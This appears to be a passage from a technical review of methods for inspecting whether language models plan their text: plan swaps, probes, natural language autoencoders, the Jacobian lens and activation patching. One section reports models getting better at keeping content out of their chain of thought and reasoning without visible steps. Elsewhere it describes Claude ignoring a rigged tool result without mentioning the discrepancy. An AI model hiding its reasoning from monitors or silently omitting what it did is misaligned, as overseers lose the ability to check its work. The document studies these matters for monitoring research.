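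To find out whether the plan or the generator was at fault, Xu and colleagues moved the same sentences into the user's prompt. Results improved by 3 to 15 points, depending on the field, but the hard fields remained difficult. When prompted directly for exactly two objects, BAGEL produced two 43% of the time, compared with 18% without any such request. The generator is therefore responsible for most of the failure, whereas in Ana's case the same control traced the fault to the plan.

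Position also mattered, because one of the systems, SDXL, reads only the first 77 tokens of its input. Moving the field sentences behind 71 words of boilerplate reduced correct colours from 67% to 20%, about the rate with no colour mentioned. A language model normally has its whole plan in context, but a long task can push the plan out, so an inspector should check that it is still there.

The study covers only 20 scenes, and its results for particular fields are weak evidence about stories. But the plans BAGEL wrote unprompted contained almost nothing that could be checked, and that probably holds for stories too. None gave a left-right arrangement and only two contained a number, so the researchers had to write specific plans themselves before they could test anything.

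### Better plans for a summarizer

Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025) ran a swap test on text in *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*. They trained Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, to summarize short stories and television episodes. Small models often invent events when they summarize, and writing a plan first is a popular remedy. One kind of plan was a numbered list of the main events, and another was a set of questions and answers about names, dates and places.

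Neither kind of plan made the summaries clearly better or more accurate than those from the same model trained without plans. The researchers then replaced the model's own event plans with plans written by the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and checked the summaries of five stories by hand. "Coverage" is the share of a story's main events that the summary includes, and "supported claims" is the share of the summary's claims that the story bears out. The paper calls the second measure faithfulness, meaning faithfulness to the source rather than the faithfulness of an explanation.

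| Version | Coverage | Supported claims | Plan adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without plans | 47% | 75% | – |
| Writes an event plan, then the summary | 43% | 74% | 92% |
| Same, with Claude's plan | 74% | 85% | 88% |
| Learns plans and summaries as separate tasks | 57% | 74% | 72% |

When the model wrote from its own plans, it followed 92% of the items, but a quarter of its claims were false. The plans contained invented events at about the same rate as the summaries, and the model copied these events into its text, so high adherence to a bad plan didn't help the reader.

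With Claude's plans, which were almost free of errors, the share of unsupported claims fell from 26% to 15%, a drop of about 40%. The remaining unsupported claims must have entered while the model was writing, and Grenander and colleagues saw it follow the plan for a while and then start making things up. Swapping the plan can therefore separate the planner's errors from the writer's, which measuring adherence can't do.

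The gain in coverage is harder to credit to the plans. The model sometimes wrote such a long plan that it ran out of room for the summary, and a ready-made plan removes that problem whatever it contains. Claude also had an unfair advantage because it made its plans from human-written summaries, not from the stories. With only five stories, the exact percentages mean little, and two automatic measures of accuracy gave conflicting results on whether Claude's plans helped.

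The last row of the table gives a baseline for adherence. The model in that row writes its summaries without a plan in context, yet they match 72% of the items in the plans it produces separately, because both come from the same story. This model was trained differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the 92% adherence would have occurred without a plan in context.

### An agent's plan as its task goes on

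An agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, often writes its plan at the start and may act on it for hours. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran a removal test at each step of such tasks in a simulated household, where an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B finds objects, heats or cleans them, and puts them somewhere. Before the agent's second action, they asked it to list its planned steps. Afterwards they replayed each task twice with the same actions and observations, once with the messages containing the plan and once without them.

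They measured the angle between the two versions' activations just before each action, but did not compare the actions themselves. The measure is 0 if the activations point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Averaged over 80 tasks, it fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. It fell similarly in a smaller Llama model.

The plan's influence may have moved into the record of what the agent did, so the shrinking difference doesn't show that the agent forgot its plan. Suppose the plan was to fetch a mug from the sink and heat it. After one step, both histories, with and without the plan, include the agent's remark that it is going to the sink for a mug, so a model can infer much of the plan without being given it. The missing plan also wasn't replaced with filler, so some of the initial difference may come from the extra messages rather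 than their content. Mehta and Datta point out both problems and list filler, shuffled plans and paraphrases as controls that still need to be run. In a small set of tasks with Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length before acting, the difference grew over time instead.

In a separate experiment, the agent completed 57% of tasks with its full history, 22% when it could see only the instructions and the last four messages, and 21% when it could see those and the plan. The researchers no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they can't say how certain these figures are. Still, the agent probably did worse with less history because it needed to know what it had already tried and seen. There is no sign here that it needed the plan.

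Long stories may behave the same way. If three chapters have shown Ana looking for a buyer, changing "sells" to "keeps" in the plan before the last chapter may have no effect, even if the same change before chapter one would have altered the whole book. An inspector should therefore try each edit at several points during generation and report the point at which each was made.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

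All these tests check whether the text follows the plan. They don't show why the model chose that plan. If it planned to write about a flood because the user had mentioned living by a river, the plan could pass every test without mentioning the user.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested how much a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The same year, Turpin and colleagues showed that this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, whether the reasoning contains every step needed to reach the output. It treats two other properties as separate: whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached the output, and whether the output matches the reasoning. Plan adherence measures only whether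 the output matches the written plan.

Developers can train models to reason more faithfully, to some extent. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and ran the model with and without the cue. A second model then read the reasoning from the run with the cue and tried to predict the first model's answer without it. The reasoning counted as faithful if the prediction was right. If it was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to admit the cue's influence, and training favoured the rewritten version over the original.

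For the open model gpt-oss-120b, this training made a monitor 35 points more accurate at telling whether a cue had swayed the answer. The measure combines how many influenced answers the monitor catches with how many uninfluenced ones it correctly identifies, so a model can't score well by attributing every answer to the cue. The training makes the model more likely to disclose that it deferred to a professor, but doesn't stop it from deferring.

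The gain was only 2 points when the changes to the question were more varied, such as asking for the least instead of the most. The improvement also did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer. The model seems to have learned to report a certain kind of influence rather than to describe its reasoning accurately in general. Hase and Potts did not study story plans, but the same reward would suit them because a good plan would let a reader predict how changing the request would change the story.

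Another approach rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's output, as measured by mutual information. In Bakker and Anwar's *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), this made reasoning and output more consistent and partly restored monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The method uses no labels or monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a monitor. But a plan that perfectly predicts a story can still omit the reason for it, as in the example of the user by the river.

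Training can also make written plans less faithful by accident. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding only the final output may still change the reasoning if the same weights produce both, as they do in POLARIS. In the Gemini 4 Argon run, a penalty accidentally reached the reasoning and quickly hid a behaviour. A developer who rewards only the finished stories therefore can't assume that the plans will stay as faithful as they were.

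### Models that write less down

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were poor at keeping things out of their written reasoning when told to, and presented this weakness as reassuring. By November, another OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), had found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training can do more without writing out any reasoning. Some architectural changes also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text by other models can increase models' control over what their reasoning contains. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

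AISI reached a similar conclusion in December from tests of unreleased models. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The testers told the models to do this, so the results don't show how often models do it unasked.

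Written reasoning is still useful. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning do better than monitors that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. For plans, that is a reason to ask the model for a long, specific outline, which also gives the inspector more items to edit.

A model that can solve maths problems that take a student 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, can probably also work out the plot of a short story without writing it down, though nobody has measured this for fiction. If it can, inspectors will learn less from removing the outline than they used to, because a strong model may write much the same story without it. The results for Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1 may not hold for such a model either, so each new model needs its own tests.

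The plan may also leave out decisions that matter. One way to look for them is to keep the plan fixed and see what else the stories have in common. If the foreman confesses in 95 of Ana's 100 stories and the plan doesn't include a confession, we can't tell from the stories whether the model decided on it before starting or just tends to make liars confess when it reaches that point.

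## Reading plans from the activations of ordinary language models

If the foreman confesses in 95 of Ana's 100 stories, the model may have planned the confession before it wrote the first sentence. An inspector can look for signs of such a plan in the activations at the end of the prompt, which the model computes before it picks the first word. But all 100 stories start from the same prompt, so those activations are identical in every run. To find a pattern that predicts a confession, if one exists, the inspector needs many different prompts, some that lead to confessions and some that don't.

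### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose the inspector writes 1,000 prompts about different liars, has the model write one story from each, and notes whether the liar confesses. For each prompt she saves the activation $h$ from one layer at the last position. A linear probe multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$\hat p(\text{confession} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(w^\top h + b)\big)}$$

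Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ and leaves the language model alone. A sum of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.82. If the liar then confesses, the loss is 0.20, and if not, it is 1.70. To predict a later word, such as the rhyme of a couplet, the probe computes one sum per candidate word and divides the probability among them. To predict a number, such as the length of the response, it uses the sum itself as its prediction. The usual score is then $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

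$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (y_n - \hat y_n)^2}{\sum_n (y_n - \bar y)^2}$$

A probe should be judged only by its accuracy on stories left out of its training. An activation often has about 4,000 numbers, so a linear probe trained on 800 stories can almost always fit their labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. With 200 held-out stories, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

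That 70% means little without baselines. If 70% of the stories contain a confession, a probe that always predicts one does equally well. A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than guessing on the test stories. If it does better, the test is flawed, for example because some test stories are near-copies of training stories. The inspector should also train a simple classifier on only the words of the prompts, because a story set in a police station is likely to contain a confession, and word counts can be enough to predict it.

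The word-count baseline matters most for claims about planning. The model computes the activation from the prompt, so the activation can't contain information about the story that the prompt lacks. A good probe score shows that the model has put some of this information into a form that a simple formula can extract. If the word-count baseline scores just as well, the probe's score is not evidence that the model has worked out anything about the ending.

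A more powerful probe can do some of the computation itself. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, argue that a probe's score reflects both what the activation contains and what the probe can learn, and that it depends on the probe's size and the amount of training data. This is a reason to start with linear probes and to report how the score changes with larger probes.

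### Decoding a response before it begins

Early studies tried to decode only text a short way ahead. In 2023, Pal and colleagues decoded upcoming tokens from a single activation, though they did not call this planning. In 2024, Pochinkov and colleagues reported that activations at a change of context may contain information about the next paragraph. According to Hanna and Ameisen, Pochinkov tried a year later to decode the topic of a paragraph that a model was about to start. He used Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a different prompt and has a model describe its content. He took successful decoding as evidence of planning.

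Dong and colleagues went further and tried to predict properties of the whole response from the end of the prompt. They tested eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, half of them tuned to follow instructions. Their probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, somewhat more powerful than linear probes. They balanced the classes, so the chance level is known. The table also gives the number of hidden units at which accuracy started to level off and the layers where the probes worked best.

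| Property of the response | Chance | Hidden units | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | – | 16 | Middle |
| Number of steps in a maths solution | – | 16 | Middle |
| Which of four animals enters the story | 25% | 32 | Late |
| Which of five answers the model gives after explaining | 20% | 32 | Late |
| Whether its answer to a hard question is right | 50% | 8 | All but the first few |
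| Whether its stance on a factual claim is correct | 50% | 8 | All but the first few |

The probes beat chance on all four classification tasks, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the true values. A probe trained on one collection of prompts also worked on another, though usually less well. When Dong and colleagues prompted the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions, and those from the untuned models barely correlated with the real lengths. The activations therefore contained information about length that was missing from the models' estimates.

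Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt, but several of their results could reflect properties of the prompt rather than a plan. A probe that predicts whether an answer will be right may only be detecting that the question is hard. A reader could guess from the prompt alone that a question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem calls for a long answer. The baselines, chance and the models' own estimates, are too weak to rule out such cues. Dong and colleagues also leave open whether the information they decoded influences the response.

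Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animals. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. They kept only the stories with the four most common animals, which left at least 600 examples for most models. On Llama-3-8B, one of the original models, their probes reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. This is close to the original result and far above the roughly 0.25 expected by chance. Probes on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B came close to 0.6, and those on the other Qwen3 models stayed below 0.5.

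They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the activations at the last position of the first prompt, in every layer, with those from the second. Whatever the probes had read at that position now came from the second prompt. If that information determined the animal, the models should have produced the second prompt's animal. Every model they tested did so in fewer than 10% of cases and kept the original animal in more than 70%.

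The model could still attend to the rest of the original prompt during this test. If the first sentence is about a farm, the model can choose a farm animal when it reaches the animal's name, whatever the last position contains. That would explain both the good probe scores and the failed replacement. A plan spread over several positions would also survive the replacement, so the test doesn't show that the model had no plan. Hanna and Ameisen's other reason for doubt comes from the stories. In one, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", and almost any animal could have been small and curious, so the model didn't need to choose the fox before it reached the word.

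### Information for the next word or for later ones

Some text, like the list 0, 2, 4, 6, is easy to predict without any planning. In ordinary prose, information that helps a model predict the next word often helps it predict later ones too. To predict "boat" in "The sailor tied up his boat and walked to the harbour office", a model needs to represent that the scene is about ships. The same representation makes "harbour" easier to predict, so a probe could decode "harbour" early even if the model had computed nothing specifically to help predict it.

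In 2024, Wu, Morris and Levine called this explanation breadcrumbs. They called the alternative pre-caching, in which the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token because a later token will need it. Only pre-caching resembles planning. To tell the two apart, they changed how models train. Normally, the activation $h_i$ at position $i$ affects the loss $L_i$ for the next token and, through attention, the losses for later tokens as well. The training signal it receives has two parts:

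$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial h_i}}_{\text{next token}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j > i} \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial h_i}}_{\text{later tokens}}$$

Their "myopic" training removes the sum on the right. Later positions can still use information from position $i$, but training no longer rewards computation at position $i$ for being useful to them. If the myopic model predicts text as well as a normal one, breadcrumbs are enough. If it does clearly worse, the normal model was benefiting from pre-caching.

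On a synthetic task designed to reward looking ahead, Wu, Morris and Levine found clear pre-caching. On ordinary text, their results mostly suggested breadcrumbs, although pre-caching increased with model size. The models were small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026. The test also requires training a second model from scratch, which someone inspecting a finished model usually can't do.

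The model can use breadcrumbs at later positions, so a breadcrumb could count as forward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. It is less likely to meet their requirement of backward planning.

### Planning horizon and unused continuations

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how far ahead a model plans without relying on a probe's accuracy. They compressed sets of activations into discrete codes, one for everything the model had computed while reading a prefix and another for the final activation from which it produced a particular later token. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information between them. If the mutual information is high for a token ten places later, the model's early computation is related to that token.

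Small models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small were trained on different tasks. In sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information was highest for the first generated token and about a fifth as high ten tokens later. When models instead had to find a four-node path through a graph from a start to a goal, the prefix code contained more information about the third node than about the second. This would make sense if the model works backwards from the goal.

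Each graph had two correct paths and one wrong one, with no nodes in common. Looking only at the problems that a model solved, the researchers compared how much information the prefix code contained about the correct path it did not take and about the wrong path. Some models trained to predict the next token and others to predict several upcoming tokens at once:

| Path length | Training target | Problems solved | Unused correct path : wrong path |
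|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | Next token | 92% | 7.6 |
| 4 nodes | Several tokens | 88% | 6.3 |
| 6 nodes | Next token | 60% | 1.5 |
| 6 nodes | Several tokens | 85% | 1.8 |

All the ratios are above 1, so the models encoded more information about a correct path they never wrote than about a wrong one. They may have compared two complete paths, or only marked which connections lead towards the goal. Either way, a continuation decoded by an inspector may be an option the model never used. This could also happen in verse, if a model represents several rhymes before writing one.

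The method uses a trained compressor instead of trained probes, and the compressor's codes discard much of what the activations contain. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore compare values only within an experiment and don't treat them as absolute amounts of planning. The results are also averages, so they can't identify the plan behind any one text. The researchers also used natural text, but to locate information about upcoming tokens within the network, not to measure how far ahead a model plans a story.

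### Plans that change during writing

An early plan may also give way to a different one. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, model this with Bayes' rule. Let $s$ be a possible continuation and $I$ the text so far:

$$P(s \mid I) \propto P(I \mid s)\, P(s)$$

$P(s)$ is the model's general tendency to write such a continuation, and $P(I \mid s)$ measures how well the text so far fits it. At the start of Ana's story, a tendency towards sad endings might favour selling the mill. After she spends three chapters repairing it, an ending in which she keeps it fits better. Yan and colleagues argue that a prompt written by a person leaves a model especially uncertain, because the prompt's style differs from the model's own. As the model adds its own text, the uncertainty falls and the plan settles.

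They tested this by asking Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B for lists of 60 guesses at people's heights. At each comma, they fitted a linear regression to predict the third number after it from the activation. $R^2$ was low early in the lists and rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1.0 for Qwen. They think later numbers match the plan more closely because the plan has stopped changing.

The figures make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each regression had more than 3,500 inputs but only 69 lists to fit. Yan and colleagues describe $R^2$ as goodness of fit and do not mention separate test lists. A penalty on the weights limits overfitting but may not prevent it. The models always generated their most probable token, which can make lists repetitive. If later numbers began to repeat a pattern, they would, like the even numbers, become easier to predict without any firmer plan.

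A second experiment examined the models' output but not their activations. After 64 random numbers with a mean of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, and later numbers drifted back towards the true mean. When Llama had generated the 64 preceding numbers itself, its first number averaged 9.4. This is consistent with a false start that the model then corrects. But Qwen's first numbers did not differ significantly between the two conditions for any of the seven means tested.

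Dong and colleagues also applied their probes throughout the response. Accuracy was high at the beginning, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpreted this as a global plan, then more local writing, then a clearer plan. However, they had trained the probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so the dip could mean that the information had changed form, as can happen between checkpoints, rather than that the plan had faded. Training a new probe at each position would help distinguish these cases. Either way, an inspector should take readings at several points, because a correct reading at the end of the prompt may describe an ending that the model later abandons.

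### Natural language autoencoders

To train a probe, someone must first decide what it should detect. The inspector of Ana's stories would have to suspect a confession before she could train a probe to find one. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 describe activations in words without requiring that decision.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to inspect. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the squared difference between the original activation $h$ and the reconstruction $\hat h(z)$ from the description $z$:

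$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer has to choose discrete words, as the anchor-word model did, so it uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction.

This objective does not require the description to make sense to a person. Without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty also helps keep the descriptions readable. Training on the summaries alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

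When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line about the man who saw a carrot, the description of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and the possible rhyme "habit". To check this, they rewrote the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house" and the carrots with cheese. They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation at the line break. When this change was strong enough, the most common endings became "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

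The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were strange. The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made Claude more likely to say it. The researchers tried to address this with a different task, in which Claude gave even numbers because its instructions said that they earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Claude choose odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. This shows that a description can capture more than a word Claude is about to say, but the couplet edit might still have worked just by making "mouse" more likely.

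Another concern is that the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, could guess a plan that the activation doesn't contain. If the activation encoded only that a man had to grab a carrot and that a rhyme was due, the verbalizer could still infer "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that it has less opportunity to guess from a single activation than from the whole text, but they have not shown this.

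The method also found an answer that Claude had worked out in advance. A user asked Claude to calculate a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had calculated 491 before using the tool and relied on its own result. A separate method, which estimates how much internal features contribute to an output, confirmed this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude was still reading the problem.

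Descriptions often contain false details. One for the carrot couplet referred to a nonexistent earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet". The researchers advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring positions, because recurring claims about the input were true more often. To check whether the two copies used a private code, they also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

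Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions become more informative as they train the verbalizer and the reconstructor, while the model under inspection stays the same. In one test, the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations supported the right classification 83% of the time at the start of training and 86% at the end. The rate of false claims stayed about the same, and the writing in the descriptions got worse.

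A rising curve of this kind therefore shows improvement in the tool that reads the activations, not in the generator's plan. To track how a generator changes during its own training, an inspector would need an autoencoder for each checkpoint, all trained in the same way and reconstructing activations about equally well. Even then, the verbalizers would differ because each starts as a copy of its checkpoint, and a more capable checkpoint might simply be better at describing activations.

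### The Jacobian lens

The other method, the Jacobian lens, uses no second language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) present it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* as a way to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens measures how a small change in an activation affects what the model goes on to say. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which a small part of the brain's information is available to many processes at once.

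For each layer $\ell$, they computed how changes in the activation at position $i$ affect the final-layer activations at that position and every later position $j$. They averaged the results over positions and over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{i,\; j \ge i,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,j}}{\partial h_{\ell,i}}\right]$$

Here $L$ is the final layer. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's own output layer, which gives a ranked list of words. If moving the activation slightly in some direction raises the score of "fight" by 0.3 in one text, 0.2 in another and 0.1 in a third, the lens uses the average, 0.2. Averaging is meant to pick out directions that generally stand for a word, rather than those that happen to lead to it in a single text.

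An older tool, the logit lens, applies the output layer directly to activations from earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues find that it agrees with the Jacobian lens in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens gives readable results in earlier layers than the logit lens does. In roughly the first third of the network, both produce mostly noise.

The researchers gave Claude the line "The soldier marched into the night," and applied the lens at the start of the next line. It showed "fight", and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." They then swapped the amounts of "fight" and "light" in the activations and left everything else unchanged. This made "morning" more likely than "coming" just before the end of the line, and the ending became "morning light".

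The change to "morning" suggests backward planning, because a word before the rhyme changed to fit the new rhyme. But "morning" and "light" often occur together, so adding "light" might have favoured "morning" by simple association. The result also comes from a single couplet. The larger tests of the lens were about reasoning. For example, when Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

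The lens covers only single-token words. For Ana's story, it might show "guilty" at the end of the prompt, but it has no entry for "the foreman confesses to Ana". The inspector would have to infer that event from separate words, much as a reader of anchor words does.

A word can also show up in the lens without affecting the text. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether they asked it to name a famous author in that language or to continue the passage. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

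When Claude continued a text whose lines all had about the same width, it broke its own lines in the right places, which requires keeping track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude how long the lines were, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Claude can therefore use information about where a line should end without that information appearing in the lens, so an empty reading does not rule out a plan.

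## Changing the activations to see whether the plan shapes the text

A readout can show "rabbit" at a line break even if the model never uses that information, so the next step is to change the activations there and see whether the text changes. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and the couplet about the carrot. Several groups have since run similar tests on other models, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

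### The rabbit experiment

After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. They had expected Claude to improvise, using the sound of "grab it" and the subject of the poem to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

When they suppressed "rabbit" at that token, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green", using a representation they had found in a different poem, Claude became more likely to end the line with "green". The same change had no effect at any other token.

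Claude also planned backward, choosing the words before the rhyme to fit it. The researchers traced what led Claude to write "like" and found the "rabbit" representation again, promoting comparisons of the form "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude dropped the comparison and wrote a line that suits "habit".

In a larger test, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the representation may carry the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

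The 70% figure doesn't measure how often Claude plans. Injecting "green" shows that a word placed at the line break can control the line, but Claude might not have put any word there by itself. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence of planning because Claude had formed its representation of that word without intervention.

### Features, patches and steering vectors

No single number in an activation stands for "rabbit". To suppress the word without disturbing everything else, Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's multi-layer perceptrons with parts that are easier to interpret. In its simplest form, a transcoder takes the input $h$ of one perceptron and predicts its output $m$:

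$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde m = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of $z$ are features like those of a sparse autoencoder, and ideally each one responds to a single concept. The transcoder for Claude had 30 million features across all layers. The researchers labeled features by looking at the texts that activated them most.

They then built a feature circuit, a diagram of how the features influence one another and the output. For the carrot couplet, this takes four steps:

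1. Run the model on the couplet and record which features are active.
2. Hold the attention patterns fixed and work backwards from "rabbit", computing how much each feature contributed to its score.
3. Remove the weak links and group similar features by hand. What remains is a path from "it" to features for words that rhyme with it, then to "rabbit" at the line break, and finally to the last word.
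4. Return to the original model, change one group of features from $z$ to $z'$, and add $W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$ to the perceptron's output. If the circuit is right, the text should change as it predicts.

The last step is essential because the circuit describes the transcoder's imperfect imitation of the model, and nobody can interpret the part the imitation gets wrong. The imitation also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so the circuit doesn't show why the line break attends to "it". Lindsey and colleagues say their circuits gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

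Activation patching can test whether the activation at the line break affects the rhyme in an open model, and it doesn't require a transcoder. An inspector could run the model on a second prompt with a different rhyme, such as "He saw a carrot and took a bite", and save one layer's activation at the line break. She then runs the model on the original prompt, replaces that layer's activation at the line break with the saved one, and lets the model continue. If the new line ends in "night" or "light", the activation at the line break in that layer can determine the rhyme.

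A patch replaces everything the activation contains, including the topic of the line, so the two prompts should differ as little as possible. Steering avoids some of this problem by averaging over many prompts. The inspector collects the activations $h$ for lines with rhyme $s$ and for lines with rhyme $t$, and adds the difference between the averages:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar h^{(t)} - \bar h^{(s)})$$

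Suppose an activation has just two numbers, which average (2, 5) for lines ending in "-ight" and (4, 1) for lines ending in "-ear". The direction from "-ight" to "-ear" is then (2, −4). Steering with a strength $\alpha$ of 1.5 adds 1.5 times this direction, which turns an activation of (3, 4) into (6, −2). Both numbers are now beyond the "-ear" average, as often happens when researchers make steering strong enough to work reliably. A patch, by contrast, always inserts an activation that the model produced, although in a different context.

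### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

A planned rhyme can affect a line in many ways, most of them hard to measure, so Hanna and Ameisen began with the choice between "a" and "an". They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records", of which 105 required "an".

The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They scored "a" and "an" separately because a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time overall. All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest never wrote "an", and the middle two wrote it only some of the time. Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

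When given the correct article, even the smaller models produced the intended noun fairly often. A second task, with prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", showed more clearly that small models could work out an answer without using it to choose the word before it. They calculated the right number but wrote "there are 1 dog".

The circuits of the largest model contained features for "accountant" that were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen set such planning features to zero in examples that a model had got right, which made "an" less likely. In examples that a model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism, but far fewer planning features were active when they failed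 to write "an" than when they succeeded.

Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. The models write "a" by default, so a planned "therapist" has little influence on the "a" before it, while a planned "accountant" helps explain why the model writes "an".

Boosting random features didn't help, which suggests that the improvement did not come from disturbing the network in general. Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" simply because it points in a similar direction to the output vector for "an", without any reasoning from noun to article. They repeated the changes while freezing all the other features, which left only the direct effect. The effects became much weaker, and boosting now harmed the result as often as it helped, so most of the influence must pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

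Hanna and Ameisen argue against the possibility that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. They point out that the models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where this is much less plausible.

The ability doesn't carry over to every similar choice. When models had to choose "el" or "la" before a Spanish noun, none chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time. The researchers found few planning features in this task, and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, a noun determines the measure word that comes before it, somewhat as "bread" calls for "loaf". Using ten sentences, the researchers replaced the planning features in one sentence with those from another and got the expected new measure word 52% of the time at best. They conclude that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with those that come up often in training.

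### Couplets in the Qwen-3 models

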